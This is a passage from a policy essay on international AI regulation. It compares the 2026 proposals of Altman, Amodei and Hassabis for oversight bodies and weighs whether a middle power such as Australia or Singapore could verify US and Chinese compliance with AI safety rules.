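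Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends a less demanding option, "AI safety in parallel", and presents it as modest and pragmatic. Each country would work on the safety of its own systems without having to admit an inspector, but neither would have much proof of what the other had done. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants a stronger arrangement, a pact with shared warning signs and brakes that both sides could enforce, because restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is restrained too.

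### What the heads of the companies propose

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each proposed a regulatory body in the summer of 2026. All three want the United States in charge and rules only for the most powerful models, according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. They disagree about who should have the power to stop a model's release.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes something like the American aviation authority for AI. Qualified outsiders would carry out mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. This is stricter than the example rule, which requires only that the test take place. The tests would apply above a threshold of computing power, and the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would determine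 whether they covered most of Anthropic's recent models.

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. Members would coordinate their safety rules, but each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. This design would suit governments that dislike foreign inspectors, but it gives members no way to check one another's regulators, and it would treat China as an opponent from the start.

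According to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an AI counterpart to FINRA, the body that regulates American securities brokers. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would supervise it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, and the reviews could later become a condition of selling them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such a body could hire good evaluators faster than a government agency can. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the plan leaves open whether laboratories would have to give the body access, and that industry funding raises concerns about conflicts of interest. A foreign government would share those concerns, and would also have the older concern that Americans would be reviewing American developers.

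Only Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes a body that is international from the start. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an article in which Altman calls for a "US-led international forum" that would set standards, analyse risks impartially, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Axios describes it as a body that certifies countries. This is similar to the IAIO, except that the reward would be access to American models instead of a general right to trade.

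Altman used to want more than certification. In 2023, he and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits" and restrict deployment, as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Certification would be easier for both governments and OpenAI to accept.

| Proposal | Who would judge a model | Power to stop a release | Position of other countries |
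|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forum | Experts in a US-led international body | Pressure through access to models and markets | Could join if they followed the rules |
| Amodei's agency | A federal agency or private testers it authorises | Yes, by law | Democracies first, others later if they met the standards |
| Hassabis's standards body | An industry-funded body under federal supervision | None at first, perhaps later through market access | A domestic body, with no foreign members |

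Altman's idea has had the best reception from governments so far. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that executives and heads of state discussed it over lunch at the G7 summit in June. An American-led forum is harder to dismiss as a "globalist scheme" than a UN agency, and it would give Washington a say over other countries' regulators. China would take the opposite view, because it wants every country represented and would be asking its main rival for a certificate. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* urges governments to accept the companies' offer but put enforcement behind it. Enforcement is sensible because a company that controls the reward for following the rules will also influence who receives it.

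### A verifier from a middle power

The United States and China could instead ask a third country to do the checking. In 1986 six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, offered to monitor a halt in American and Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States did not accept. A country such as Australia could do the monitoring for AI. It has no leading developer to protect, belongs to the network of AI institutes and signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models. After the Medicare breach, it also has a strong interest in knowing what American companies' agents are doing.

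Australian evaluators might visit a laboratory in each of two rival countries, watch the outside test and report only whether the laboratory had met the rule. National regulators would arrange the visits and remain responsible for enforcement. If the Australians kept everything else confidential, each country would have better evidence of the other's compliance than a certificate provides, without admitting its rival's officials.

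China would probably refuse Australia as an inspector because Australia is an American ally and shares intelligence with the United States, so anything its inspectors learned in Shanghai might reach Washington. Singapore would be easier for China to accept and has led joint tests, but it depends on both powers for trade and might hesitate to accuse either. A pair of countries might work better. Washington would choose one and Beijing the other, and every visit would include evaluators from both. If the evaluators disagreed, they could publish separate findings. The pair would also need enough specialists to challenge a developer's account of its own model, and nearly all such specialists now work for the companies or governments they would be checking.
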